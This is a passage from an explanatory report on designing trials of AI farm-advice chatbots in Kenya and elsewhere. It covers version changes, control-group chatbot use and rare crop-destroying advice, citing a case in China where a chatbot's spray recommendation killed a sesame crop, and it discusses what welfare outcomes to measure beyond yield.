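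Researchers could keep the trial on one version of the advisor, but farmers would miss improvements and the results would be out of date when they appeared. A better design would record which version gave each answer and, if the developer agrees, give the new version to a random half of users first. After the trial, the researchers could put the farmers' questions to the latest version and have agronomists judge whether its advice would have led to different decisions. This would show whether the old result was still relevant, though not what would have happened to the harvest.

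Researchers can also adjust an experiment as results come in. Precision Development did this to choose how to enroll farmers in Ama Krushi. It tried several kinds of phone call and, after each wave, assigned more farmers to the ones that were working best. This method suits outcomes that researchers can see within days. A harvest takes months, so an experiment based on incomes could adjust only once a season. Using ratings or the number of questions per farmer would allow faster adjustment, but it would find the version that did best on those proxies, not necessarily the one that raised incomes most.

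### Control farmers with chatbots of their own

Farmers in the control group can also ask an AI about their crops. If 30% of the farmers offered the advisor use it, but 10% of the control group use something equally good, the difference in use is 20 percentage points. The trial then needs 25 times as many farmers as it would if everyone offered the advisor used it and no one in the control group used an equivalent. If 30% used the advisor and no one in the control group used an equivalent, it would need about 11 times as many.

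This is probably a small problem so far in most rural areas. Less than 1% of ChatGPT use comes from low-income countries, according to the World Bank's *Small AI, Big Impact* (2026), although that figure excludes Kenya and Nigeria, which are lower-middle-income. Many of GiveDirectly's recipients in Rwanda had no smartphone before the pilot, and free chatbots did not handle their language well.

In Nakuru, by contrast, any of three developments could make control farmers more like treated ones. FarmerChat is open to anyone there with a smartphone, and its total number of users doubled between February and September 2026. The mobile operator Safaricom and the nonprofit Opportunity International have announced another chatbot, FarmerAI, for Kenyan potato farmers, and Nakuru is one of the country's main potato counties. IFPRI is also preparing a trial of digital-skills training in Nakuru and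 neighboring Nyandarua.

Researchers can ask control farmers in every survey which apps they use, but can't fairly stop them from using AI. In a few years, almost every group may have it. Trials would then have to compare a specialized farm advisor with the general chatbots that farmers already have. That comparison is more useful anyway to a government deciding whether to pay for its own advisor.

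### Rare disasters

*Farmer trusted AI after it gave good advice* (TechSpot, August 2026) reported that a 67-year-old man in Chuzhou, China, lost about 25 acres of sesame seedlings after spraying a mixture recommended by a chatbot. The mixture included a soybean weedkiller that also kills sesame. He had distrusted the app at first but came to trust it after it gave him good advice. TechSpot got the story from other news outlets. His farm was larger than a smallholding, but the same mistake could destroy a smallholder's whole harvest.

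A trial would almost certainly miss rare but severe harm from an AI advisor. If an advisor destroyed the entire crop of one user in 1,000, average yield would fall by 0.1%, far too little to detect. Among the 1,500 farmers offered FarmerChat in Nakuru, there would be one or two such cases on average if they all used it, and a 22% chance of none. Researchers might not recognize a case, because crop failures are common. In Odisha, about a fifth of the farmers without the phone service lost more than half of their rice in 2022. Even if no case occurred among 1,500 users, the true rate could still be as high as one in 500, which would mean 4,000 ruined crops across two million active users.

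A trial's average results can't show whether advice contributed to a particular farmer's crop failure. Whenever a farmer in the trial loses most of a crop, agronomists should read what the advisor told her that season and judge whether it contributed. This is easier with AI advisors than with older kinds of extension, because they can store every answer. The operator would need to continue these reviews after the trial, since estimating how often such cases happen requires a service with hundreds of thousands of users.

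Trials are also too short to cover many kinds of bad season, no matter how many farmers take part. A pest outbreak or a failed rainy season may not occur during either FarmerChat trial.

### What to measure besides yield

The Nakuru trial will measure income, consumption and food security, more than most trials of phone advice have measured. But none of the four registered trials lists debt, family labor or pesticide exposure among its outcomes. An advisor could raise yields in all four trials while families borrowed more, women worked longer in the fields, or farmers sprayed more often without protective clothing.

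A trial aimed at welfare would first measure what the household has left after paying for inputs, hired labor and loan interest. It would record the price the farmer got for her crop and check her purchases against shop or order records, as the lime trials did. Researchers would also ask who did the extra work and whether anyone had felt ill after spraying.

Ideally, researchers would report the worst outcomes separately, such as the share of households that lost most of their crop, sold animals to repay a loan or went without food before the next harvest. They would report effects for poor and better-off farmers as well as the average, and plan those comparisons before seeing the data. If an advisor might change local prices, they would assign it by market area instead of by village.

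A trial could include some farmers who should buy nothing, to judge the advice itself. An agronomist would have to work out the best choice from each farmer's costs and soil, because the official recommendation may be unprofitable for some farmers.

The last survey should come at least a year after the first advice, and preferably after a bad season. *Text-message business training helped Kenyan entrepreneurs briefly, but gains faded* (Nordqvist, 2026) reports that the training improved entrepreneurs' knowledge and management at first, but the effects had disappeared a year after the training began. Harm from debt can take even longer to show. A farmer who borrows for fertilizer in a good year may look better off at harvest and still owe the money when the next rains fail.
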